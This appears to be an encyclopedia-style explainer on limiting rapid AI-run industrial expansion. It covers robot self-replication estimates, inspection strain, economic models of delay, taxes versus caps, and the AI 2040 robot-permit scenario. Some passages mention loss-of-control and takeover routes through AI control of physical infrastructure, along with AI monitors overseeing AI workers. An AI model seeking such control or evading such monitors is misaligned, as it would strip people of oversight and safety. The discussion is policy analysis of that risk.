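# Proposals to license, cap or throttle rapid automated industrial expansion

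## What is rapid automated industrial expansion, and why would anyone limit it?

Automated industrial expansion is growth in physical production in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots do most of the designing, building and running, including making more robots. This has not happened yet. Factories use millions of robots, but people design the plants, finance them and decide where to build the next one. Some researchers worry that machines could take over enough of this work for industrial output to double in a year or less. Output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

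Proposals to keep rapid automated industrial expansion under human oversight include tradable caps on robots and chips, limits on electricity and computing power, licences for companies run by AI, compulsory human officers and mandatory off switches. Most are untried. Their value depends on whether the expansion will happen and how fast it could go.

### Robots that build robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe the mechanism most directly in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). They call the paper a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions, a caveat that also applies to its numbers wherever they are cited.

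Davidson and Hadshar's argument starts from labour. A firm can buy more machines and more power, but it cannot manufacture more workers. That would change if robots could do all physical work and AI systems could direct them. Robots would build factories, the factories would build more robots, and the larger stock of both would build the next round. Davidson and Hadshar picture many factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that the whole array replicates without any single machine having to copy itself.

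They divide the process into three stages:

- AI-directed human labour. People still do the physical work, while AI systems watch through cameras and microphones, coach each worker and coordinate whole sites.
- Fully autonomous robot factories. Robots replace the human workers, and the loop closes.
- Nanotechnology. Very small machines build larger things, on the reasoning that small objects, like bacteria, replicate faster than big ones.

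Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a formal condition for the loop to close. Let *r* be the number of new robots that each installed robot produces in a year when the stock is small, and *δ* the share of robots that retire each year. Let *a* be the stock, measured against a reference level of one billion, and *K* the strength with which a larger stock raises each robot's productivity. Robot-made growth then feeds on itself if and only if

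(*r*/*δ*) · e^(*Ka*) > 1.

Suppose each robot makes 0.1 robots a year and a fifth of the stock wears out each year. The ratio of production to wear starts at one half, so the robot population shrinks unless people keep building more. But if *K* is positive, the ratio rises with the stock, *a*, and passes one when *a* reaches ln(*δ*/*r*)/*K*. In this model, a ceiling on the number of robots below that threshold could prevent them from ever sustaining their own numbers, rather than just delaying it. The threshold is unknown because there are no data on robot-made production from which to estimate *r* or *K*. Zaccone and colleagues present their dates as conditional scenarios.

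### How fast it might go

For the first stage, Forethought estimates a one-time, roughly tenfold gain in physical output. The best workers produce up to about twice as much as the average, the best-run firms about three times as much, and people leaving office work could double the manual workforce. The product of these factors is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. Multiplying them assumes they are independent, but they probably are not, since top firms are productive partly because they hire productive people.

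The speed of the second stage is measured by doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots to double. According to Forethought, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took about six years. The tentative estimate for the first doubling under full automation is about a year, based on two calculations that both assume AI can already control a robot as well as a person controls a body.

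One estimate of how quickly factories could reproduce themselves starts from American manufacturing in 2022, which produced value equal to a little under half of its physical capital. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, the capital stock would have doubled in about two years. With better direction by AI, doubling might be two to four times faster, taking a year or less.

The other calculation treats a humanoid robot as an investment. The robot costs around $100,000 to make. Working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But new factories cost far more than rented space in existing ones, and building them in weeks would cost more still. Including these costs raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and design bring it back to about one year.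 Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

In the note's main text, the first doubling takes on the order of a year, but in the supporting appendix, the final estimate is "a few years". Growth could also speed up later. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. Their limit on how fast growth could get, one doubling every few days or weeks, is based on an analogy with fruit flies and rats, which is the weakest evidence in the note.

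The number of actual robots is growing much more slowly. The world had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in its annual count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At 9% a year, the stock doubles in about eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 new units, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady growth. A determined country can move faster. China's stock doubled within three years, from one million in 2021 to two million in 2024, according to China Daily (2025).

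Humanoid robots feature prominently in the forecasts, but manufacturers sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian news report on the federation's figures. Many buyers wanted them to generate training data for AI models rather than to do a job.

### What doubling does to an inspectorate

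Suppose a government employs inspectors to check robots and the plants that use them, and increases the number of inspectors by 5% a year, a generous rate for a public body. After five years it has 1.28 times as many inspectors. The number of robots by then depends on how quickly the robot population doubles.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Robots after five years | Robots per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
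| 1 year | 100% | × 32 | × 25 |
| 2 years | 41% | × 5.7 | × 4.4 |
| 3 years | 26% | × 3.2 | × 2.5 |
| 6 years | 12% | × 1.8 | × 1.4 |

With a six-year doubling time, the inspectors fall slightly behind, and better software or longer hours might make up the difference. With a one-year doubling time, each inspector has 25 times as many robots to check. If the number of plants grows as fast as the number of robots, a team that now visits every plant once a year would need 25 years to visit them all. The imprecision of Forethought's "a few years" matters because, in the two-year and three-year rows, the strain is serious but a government could plausibly hire enough inspectors to keep up.

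AI could do some of the inspecting, but someone would have to check the AI inspectors, and people able to do that would still be scarce.

### Why limit it, and what delay costs

The general worry is that human decisions do not speed up along with technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier course. Some institutional procedures also take a fixed amount of time. The US drug regulator must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may help explain why a key meeting on a Covid vaccine came almost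 a month after the trial results.

Loss of control is the most serious specific danger. An AI system acting against people today would depend on them to run its power stations and make its chips. According to Forethought, many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster construction brings the danger closer. It would also speed up AI development by adding energy and computing power.

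The military argument for limits is that a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly convert its lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else. This gives every country a reason to accept limits together with the others, but equally a reason to refuse limits that its rivals don't share.

A fast expansion could also disrupt livelihoods before governments had time to respond. In the first stage, many people would do manual work because no one would pay for their mental work anymore. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes one of its scenarios from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which automation is complete within 20 years and wages rise a little at first, then collapse before the process ends. If the same change took two generations, governments would have time to rebuild tax systems and pensions.

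Limits would also delay the benefits of robot labour. Cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and give everyone the material comfort that only the richest now enjoy. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they do not think fast progress is worse than slow progress. Delay would also sacrifice a great deal of output in the same fast-growth scenario that makes limits attractive. If robots double every year, a one-year pause leaves the world with half as many robots at every later date as it would otherwise have had, until some natural limit binds. This would be a serious loss for people who would have lived on what those robots produced.

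### Whether it will happen at all

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives forecasts of AI's effect on growth that range from about 0.12% of extra growth a year, derived from the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, to 30% a year or more, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take the high figure seriously. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. In their simplest model, output equals technology multiplied by capital raised to a power *β*, and capital includes AI workers. Doubling capital therefore multiplies output by 2 to the power *β*. Research also raises output, though with diminishing returns, and they put its contribution at about 0.32, based on earlier work on American productivity. Growth accelerates without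 limit if *β* + 0.32 exceeds 1, and they think *β* is above the 0.68 this requires.

They then consider nine objections and find none of them likely to block explosive growth. One is that land and energy would run short. They estimate that the world could build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now and use about a thousand times as much energy, which leaves ample room for a burst of growth at 30% a year. There is less room for the faster scenario, because at one doubling a year a hundredfold increase takes under seven years. Another objection is that building is slow. They reply that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached 15%, so 30% is only twice a known rate. That precedent gives much less support to a one-year doubling of robots, which means growth of 100% a year. Forethought offers a closer precedent in solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose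 numbers doubled about every two years while demand was strong. But those were single products, and they drew on an economy that was not itself doubling.

Automation may come slowly because some tasks, including general-purpose robotics, are far harder to automate than others. Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection more compelling than most. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a worked example in which physical tasks need so much computation that human manual labor remains the bottleneck for most of a century. The example assumes that computing power grows by only 22% a year. If it doubled every year, the bottleneck would last about 27 years.

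They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI comes to do nearly all human work. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies to them and disputes the 0.32 figure. It argues that returns to research would drift towards zero without major breakthroughs, while the model assumes they hold steady far outside the range of past experience. It also argues that production cannot grow far beyond what people consume. It still predicts a real and possibly dramatic speed-up, and doubts only that growth of 30% could last.

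The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different kind of doubt, because they regard AI as a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the making of useful products, and both from their early adoption and the slow adaptation of organisations around them. Each stage can only go so fast, so the large effects take decades, as they did when factories switched to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor find it strange that a disappointing model release should win people over to their view, and by the same reasoning an impressive one should not refute it. Their view would be refuted if AI did the adapting itself. People had to redesign the old factories around electric motors, but in the proposed industrial loop machines would redesign their own factories. Humans would still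 decide on permits, liability and investment, at least at first.

Nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether explosive industrial growth will come, though the number of robots so far favours the sceptics. This uncertainty is a stronger objection to some limits than to others. A rule that delays every new factory would be a burden whether or not explosive growth ever came, while a ceiling of, say, 30% a year on growth in the robot stock would require little today beyond record-keeping, since the stock is growing at 9%.

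### Caps, throttles and licences

A cap is a legal limit on the quantity of something, such as robots, chips, electricity or computing power, or on how fast that quantity grows. The government may divide the cap into permits that firms can trade, as in the robot cap in the policy scenario *AI 2040*.

A throttle slows growth without setting a ceiling. Taxes, permit queues and compulsory human approvals all work this way. Small delays compound if they recur. Suppose each round of factory building takes a year and doubles the number of robots. If a new approval adds six months to every round, doubling takes 18 months, and the number of robots grows about 10-fold in five years instead of 32-fold.

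A licence is permission that a firm must hold before it operates. It can carry conditions, such as a requirement to name a person who can stop the plant, and the authority that grants it can revoke it. A licence limits who may expand and on what terms, but it limits total expansion only if the authority is willing to refuse applicants.

### Five tests of enforceability

A limit can be wise and still fail because nobody can enforce it. Five questions apply to every proposal.

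1. Can officials measure the quantity? The standard definition of an industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes. It leaves out professional service robots, of which manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). A cap on one category invites firms to build the other. This is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to a place or form that the rule does not cover.

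2. Are there few enough points of control? A regulator can watch a handful of chip plants or grid connections much more easily than a million workshops. The physical bulk of large computing facilities makes AI development easier to regulate, as Erdil and Besiroglu observe, at least until better software lets smaller facilities do the same work. Robots that make robots could multiply the number of manufacturers along with the machines.

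3. Can inspectors detect evasion? From the 1780s to the 1840s England banned the export of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and the workers themselves, and Parliament gave up the bans in the 1840s. A factory is harder to hide than a blueprint, but a false count of what it makes is not.

4. What does compliance cost? The bill includes lost output as well as paperwork, and it grows with the speed of expansion. A single six-month delay leaves 6% fewer robots than there would have been if the stock doubles every six years, and 29% fewer if it doubles every year. Firms will fight hardest against a rule at the moment when it matters most.

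5. Does the rule survive a rival who ignores it? Take two countries with equal robot stocks. One accepts the 18-month doubling time of the throttle above and the other keeps to 12 months. After five years the second has about three times as many robots. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, because the economic and military rewards for breaking ranks would be so large.

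## When does slowing a productive technology make economic sense?

Even an enforceable limit makes economic sense only if its benefits outweigh the lost output. Economists usually advise firms to adopt a better technology as soon as it is profitable. Delay can make sense if people use the time to learn something useful or prepare, especially when mistakes would be irreversible. Economists have begun to model how much delay is justified, though many of the numbers they use are guesses.

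### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, society will want every sector to switch back, but some will be unable to.

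Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, as people judge it today, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. Every quiet year makes people more optimistic:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In the paper's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so *λ* is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%.

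A sector should switch when the extra output it gains now exceeds the loss it risks by being stuck later. Let *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ be the output from the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ their growth rates, and *ρ* the rate at which people discount the future. Let *η* be the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *s* the yearly harm to society after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

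*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* · [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*s* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, *μλη* is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and traps the sector. The bracket is what the sector would then lose, which is all future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the new technology's harm exceeds its output.

Sectors where a disaster would do little harm should switch first. In the example, harm ranges from one to five times output, half the sectors could not switch back, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Solving the condition with these values gives the following path.

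| Years without a disaster | Probability of a disaster | Share of sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Share if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. Surprisingly, after the first couple of decades, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly than a slower-growing one. One reason is that harm grows along with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. The other is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, later output is worth nearly as much as output today, so society loses little by waiting.

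### Why firms switch too early

A firm faces the same choice but counts only the harm to itself, *f*, again as a multiple of output. The firm's condition has *f* in place of *s*, and since *f* is usually smaller, the firm switches sooner.

Take a sector where a disaster would cost society four times the sector's output and the firm twice its output, with the new technology growing by 2.6% a year. Left alone, the firm switches after about 29 years. The best date for society is nearly 40. A tax on using the technology closes the gap if it equals the harm that the firm ignores:

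tax = *μλη* · (*s* − *f*)/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) · *Q*ₙ.

If the new technology is a robot workforce, this is a robot tax. It starts at 71% of the robots' output, falls to about 20% by year 29 and reaches 12% by year 40, when the firm should switch. These rates are very sensitive to how fast the technology grows. At 3.8% a year, the tax starts at five times output, which amounts to a ban.

The right tax differs from sector to sector. A single rate delays adoption but cannot change the order in which firms adopt, and that order may be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They suggest a regulatory sandbox instead, in which low-harm sectors choose freely and high-harm sectors must wait until a set date. For robots, that might mean allowing their use in housebuilding well before allowing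 it in weapons production. Officials would need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, which is easier than calculating a tax for each.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) also finds taxes inadequate, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what developers believe. It proposes that regulators either allow immediate release or require a trial, and use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system.

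### What the case for delay depends on

The result that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly depends on harm rising with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold harm constant instead, and find that adoption happens much sooner and that a faster-growing technology should spread faster. They think rising harm is the better assumption for AI. It also seems reasonable for robots where the danger is loss of control, since a more capable robot workforce could do more damage, but it fits industrial accidents less well.

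They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. If people can only learn how automated factories fail by running some, they learn nothing while every factory is held back. Running a few closely watched plants would then be worth more than a general delay.

Reversibility matters even more. Suppose better shutdown mechanisms cut from a half to a tenth the share of sectors that could not switch back. With 2.6% growth, the share of sectors that should have switched by year 20 would then rise from 3% to 78%. So a government that can make automated plants easy to shut down has much less reason to delay them.

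The most serious limitation is that the new technology must grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. Self-replicating machines could easily exceed that rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an economy in which machines can fully replace workers. The growth rate of the stock of machines is the share of output invested times the number of machines each machine can build in a year, minus the share of the stock that wears out. If each machine can build 0.4 machines a year, half of output goes into new machines and a tenth of the stock wears out, the stock grows 10% a year, compared with 100% for machines that double in number every year.

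In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best rate of adoption falls to zero as growth approaches the discount rate. This is not a case for banning fast expansion, because the result depends on their valuing every extra dollar equally, however rich people become, which makes the future infinitely valuable in the limit.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, lets the value of extra consumption fall as people get richer. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *x* of killing everyone. To compare the two, he measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, written *v*(*c*). An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the multiple today is about six. People should keep using the AI until

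*v*(*c*) = *g*/*x*.

As people get richer, they gain less from buying more and lose more by dying, so the value they place on staying alive rises faster than their income. At some point, another year of growth is no longer worth the risk of death that comes with it.

Suppose AI raises growth (*g*) to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction (*x*). Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", but they illustrate the calculation. The ratio *g*/*x* is ten, so people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists measure with the parameter *γ*.

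If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. The multiple rises from six to ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction by then. If *γ* is 2, the value of extra consumption falls faster, and the multiple reaches ten after consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to five, below today's multiple of six, and people should never start using the technology.

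Jones finds the results for *γ* = 1 unappealing, because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a one-time risk of only about 7%. With 10% growth and *γ* = 2, the acceptable one-time risk is 4.9%, but it rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Robot-built factories would mainly supply more goods, and the value of additional goods falls fastest. The case for exempting medical research from a slowdown is therefore stronger than the case for exempting another doubling of industrial output.

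How much risk is worth accepting also depends on income. With *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7%, and someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. Poor countries may therefore have good reasons to refuse a limit that rich countries want.

Jones's model gives a reason to stop, but little reason to go slowly. Each unit of AI use carries risk, so a country that takes twice as long to reach the same point faces the same total risk. Slowing is worthwhile only if the extra time makes AI safer, a possibility Jones mentions but leaves out of his calculations. A follow-up post on *The AI Dilemma* for the Effective Altruism Forum considers pauses and, after a correction to its code, reported in August 2025 that a pause is best in some cases.

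### Can an economy adapt only so fast?

Some people who want to slow AI make the broader claim that every economy has a maximum rate of adaptation. Workers take years to retrain, wages and contracts adjust slowly, and governments often change course only at elections. They argue that progress above this rate brings disruption without benefits, because firms have not yet absorbed the previous advance.

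An economy does not always have to absorb one technology before it can benefit from the next. Firms can skip a technology they have not absorbed and adopt a later one, as many poorer countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. Some benefits also need very little adaptation. If robots make food cheaper, people gain as soon as it reaches the shops. But particular institutions probably have limits, and specific harms may begin when change outruns them.

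Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tries to find such a limit for the labour market. Firms replace workers with AI, workers lose income and spend less, and falling sales push other firms to cut costs by automating too. New kinds of jobs work against this spiral. According to Chen, the spiral runs out of control when AI capability grows faster than a threshold:

*g*\* = [(1 − *βc*)/*βc*] · *f*′ · (1 + *n*/(*d* · *f*′)).

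Here *β* is how much weak demand drives further automation, *c* is the share of wages that workers spend, *f*′ is how readily firms replace workers as AI improves, *n* is the rate at which new jobs appear, and *d* is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated. The threshold applies to the growth of AI capability. Adoption speed enters separately, through a curve that Chen holds fixed.

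With Chen's values of 0.30 for *β*, 0.85 for *c* and 0.15 for *f*′, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.44 without new jobs and slightly more with them. AI capability would have to double about every 19 months to reach it. But in Chen's simulations, new jobs roughly balance losses at a growth rate of 0.05 and fall behind at 0.20 and above, where 0.20 means doubling every three and a half years. Chen also presents 0.40 as an example of runaway displacement, though it is below the threshold. The stability equation in the proof also implies that stronger direct displacement makes the labour market more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes.

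Chen's model is a stress test, and its other assumptions also make a crisis more likely. Firms go from a tenth to nine-tenths of their eventual adoption in just over two years. Owners of capital spend only 15 cents of each dollar they earn, though Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents. The simulations behind these thresholds also leave out government responses. When Chen varied all the parameters together in 2,000 simulations, new jobs offset the losses in the median case, and about 14% of runs produced a severe fall in demand. In another simulation, large payments to households within six months kept workers' share of income above 40% even with rapid AI growth. A government worried about collapsing demand could therefore redistribute income without slowing automation.

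None of this establishes a limit on how fast automated industry should expand. Chen's model also includes physical work as one of the barriers to automation, which automated industrial expansion would remove.

### Should the brake be a tax or a cap?

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the standard answer on whether to limit an activity with a tax or a cap. Officials rarely know what it will cost firms to cut back, so a tax leaves the quantity uncertain and a cap leaves the cost uncertain. Officials should use a cap if harm rises steeply with quantity, and a tax if harm rises gently while the cost of cutting back rises steeply.

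Suppose officials tax robots at a rate they expect will stop the stock at 9 million, but robots turn out to be more profitable than they thought and firms buy 12 million. If people lose control of the robots at 10 million, the tax has failed completely. If each robot only displaces some workers, a third more workers are displaced than planned, and the government has more revenue to help them. A cap would have held the number at 9 million, but it could have given up enormous benefits if the extra robots would have been very useful.

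*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Calero prefers caps for catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where the harm could come suddenly, and taxes for unemployment, where the harm would probably rise more gradually. A tax also lets the most valuable uses continue, although a cap can do the same if firms can trade permits. As AI becomes more profitable, firms will pay more to use it, so a fixed tax will restrain its use less over time.

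The argument for capping robots to prevent loss of control is weaker when nobody knows how many robots would cause it. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number between 10 and 100 million, each additional million robots in that range adds 1.1 percentage points of risk. Expected harm then rises smoothly, even though the actual harm would be sudden. Zaccone and colleagues' condition for robots to sustain their own numbers suggests one possible threshold, but nobody has the data to calculate it. For this kind of uncertainty, Calero proposes limiting the rate of growth so that tests can detect a dangerous capability soon after it appears. This approach would also suit robots better than a cap set in advance.

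If Chen's spiral is real, unemployment also has a threshold, and a tax set slightly too low could do serious harm. The evidence for the spiral is thin. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI, but much of that gap already existed before 2019. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

A robot tax, one way to throttle automation, may delay it only briefly. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start building robots once capital per worker passes a level proportional to the price of a robot. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year and robot prices stay constant, a 10% tax on robots delays that point by almost five years. If robot prices also fall by 20% a year, the delay is less than five months. A fixed robot tax therefore has the least effect when robot prices are falling fastest,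 and officials would have to keep raising it to prolong the delay.

### Why a short pause can gain nothing

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Calero argues that a short early pause like this may leave people no better prepared. Preparation is most useful in what Calero calls a critical window, when systems are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study the problem but have not yet reached it. A pause is valuable if it lengthens that window.

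Suppose AI capability doubles every year, and the critical window runs from eight to sixteen times today's level. AI enters the window after three years and leaves it after four. If developers pause now for six months and then continue at the old speed, AI enters after three and a half years and leaves after four and a half, so researchers still get one year in the window. If developers instead slow down when AI reaches the window, so that capability doubles every two years, researchers get two years there.

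The pause could even make things worse, because of what Calero calls an overhang. While developers pause training of large models, chips keep getting cheaper and other researchers keep finding better methods, so developers can catch up quickly when the pause ends. If they are still catching up when they reach the critical window, they pass through it faster than they would have without the pause.

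Calero proposes a ceiling that rises slowly and stays in place through the critical window, with officials adjusting the pace as they learn more. It would apply mainly to the computing power that companies use for research. A rising ceiling reduces the overhang, the gap between what is possible and what is permitted, but does not remove it. If the technology could double every year and the ceiling doubles every two, the technology could reach four times the permitted level after four years, compared with sixteen times under a complete freeze. As the gap grows, breaking the limit becomes cheaper and more rewarding, and more companies and countries can do it. Calero suggests that a long slowdown might shrink the overhang by reducing demand for chips and so slowing their improvement, but admits that this is hard to predict.

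Calero lists several cases where a complete pause can still be right, including when danger arrives with no useful warning signs and when people need so much time to prepare that only a full stop would provide it. Slowing inside the critical window gives thieves longer to steal a dangerous system, so it is worth doing only if people use the time to prepare.

Calero's argument concerns AI systems, and an overhang would be less sudden with factories. A company with the chips and the methods can train a much better model within months of a limit ending, but one that has spent four years under a robot cap still has to build the robots and the factories to make them, even if it has better designs and plenty of money. Growth would probably resume at a faster rate than before, and officials would have some time to see it coming.

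## How would a tradable cap on robots and chips work?

A government could not enforce a cap on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, even though GDP is the obvious measure for a limit on growth. GDP results from the decisions of millions of firms and households, and nobody controls the total. If a law banned output from more than doubling in a year and it did so anyway, no particular firm would have done anything wrong.

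GDP figures also arrive late. American statisticians publish their first estimate for a quarter about a month after the quarter ends, and revise it for years. If output doubled every year, the economy on publication day would be 26% larger than at the start of the quarter. The estimate would be less reliable too, because statisticians have to separate changes in quantity from changes in price, and when some prices are falling very fast, two reasonable methods can give very different growth rates.

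Robots and chips are easier to regulate because each one has an owner and a location. The most detailed proposal to cap them is in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

### Zones, permits and a dividend

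In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and other countries join them. By the early 2030s, AI systems can run industry, and the participating countries limit AI-run industry too.

The parties begin by confining AI-run industry to special economic zones, areas with their own economic rules, which all parties may monitor, much as each side's auditors inspect the other's data centres. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explains why: if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, after ten years America's would have grown nine times as much as China's and could easily crush its rival. Monitors could also catch someone using medical technology to make a biological weapon.

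The countries then limit growth in the production of robots and computing power to no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American ceiling is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022.

Each robot needs a permit. Firms want many more robots than the ceiling allows, so permits become the main constraint on expansion and cost about $200,000 each. An auction is the usual way to find such a price. Suppose a government offers two permits and three firms want one each. A housebuilder would pay up to $300,000, a carmaker $220,000 and a restaurant chain $180,000. If the highest losing bid sets the price, the housebuilder and the carmaker pay $180,000 each. If the restaurant chain later finds a use worth $250,000, it can buy the carmaker's permit, and the total stays at two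 robots.

The American government pays out most of the fees as a citizens' dividend of $45,000 a person in 2032.

The robot cap also protects the limits on AI, because a country with fewer robots would take longer to build new chip factories if the agreement collapsed.

The zones may be harder to run than the permits. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, imagines people living in new apartment buildings built by armies of robots. For that to happen, either people would have to live inside the zones, or robots would have to leave the zones to work on building sites, and presumably on farms and in hospitals too. Inspectors can count robots at a gate, but they would find it much harder to keep count of robots that spend months outside.

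### Fourfold growth or one doubling a year?

Accounts of the scenario differ on how fast the ceiling rises. One figure is fourfold growth a year, which means doubling every six months, but in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, nations cap growth at one doubling a year.

The scenario's own figure for machines is fourfold growth a year. One doubling a year roughly describes the growth of the whole economy under that ceiling, and the summary probably conflates the two. It also gives GDP growth of about 85%, which is a doubling every 13 or 14 months. A footnote that a reader quotes under AI Futures Project's announcement is consistent with this. It has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, whereas ten years of fourfold growth would multiply GDP by about a million.

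Output grows more slowly than the number of machines because factories also need land, power, materials and human decisions. In the scenario, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033. If the number of machines quadruples each year, each doubling raises output by about a third.

It makes little difference whether the ceiling applies to yearly production or to the total stock. If factories make one million robots in the first year, then four, 16 and 64 million in the next three, the total rises from one million to five, 21 and 85 million. After the first couple of years, the total also grows about fourfold a year.

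This cap is so loose that an expansion at Forethought's estimated doubling time of about a year would stay under it until growth accelerated. The high permit price shows that AI Futures Project expects much faster growth without a cap. After five years at the permitted rate, there would be 1,024 times as many robots. If the number of inspectors grew by 5% a year, each would have 800 times as many robots to oversee, so people would have to hand most of the inspection to AI. In the scenario's data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries watch the AI workers and report anything suspicious to people. The zones would need something similar.

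The ceiling on chips is just as loose. Kokotajlo worries that if the agreement broke down, developers would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. At fourfold annual growth, computing power increases tenfold in 20 months and a hundredfold in 40. The scenario's answer is to destroy the new data centres if the agreement breaks down. In a comment under AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario proposes Plan A\*, a variant that restricts the supply of chips much more tightly and relies less on holding back new methods. The contributor thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

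A fourfold ceiling would not constrain any robot maker today. According to *How fast could robot production scale up?*, by the research group Epoch AI, robot production doubles about every three years on average, or 26% a year. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers could make at most 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times what they make now. That limit is set by the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, exact movement of a joint. Making 80 million humanoids at that rate would take 160 years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit.

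### Where the $45,000 comes from

Eighty million permits at $200,000 each come to $16 trillion, about half of America's current GDP. Divided among 350 million people, that is about $45,700 per person, very close to the dividend.

The match is partly a coincidence. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, a news report that quotes the scenario, the money goes only to adults and comes from "the majority of compute and robot permit fees". Paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults costs $12 trillion, or three-quarters of the robot fees. The government also sends an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults in other countries, excluding China. That adds $4.8 trillion, so chip fees would have to cover part of the total.

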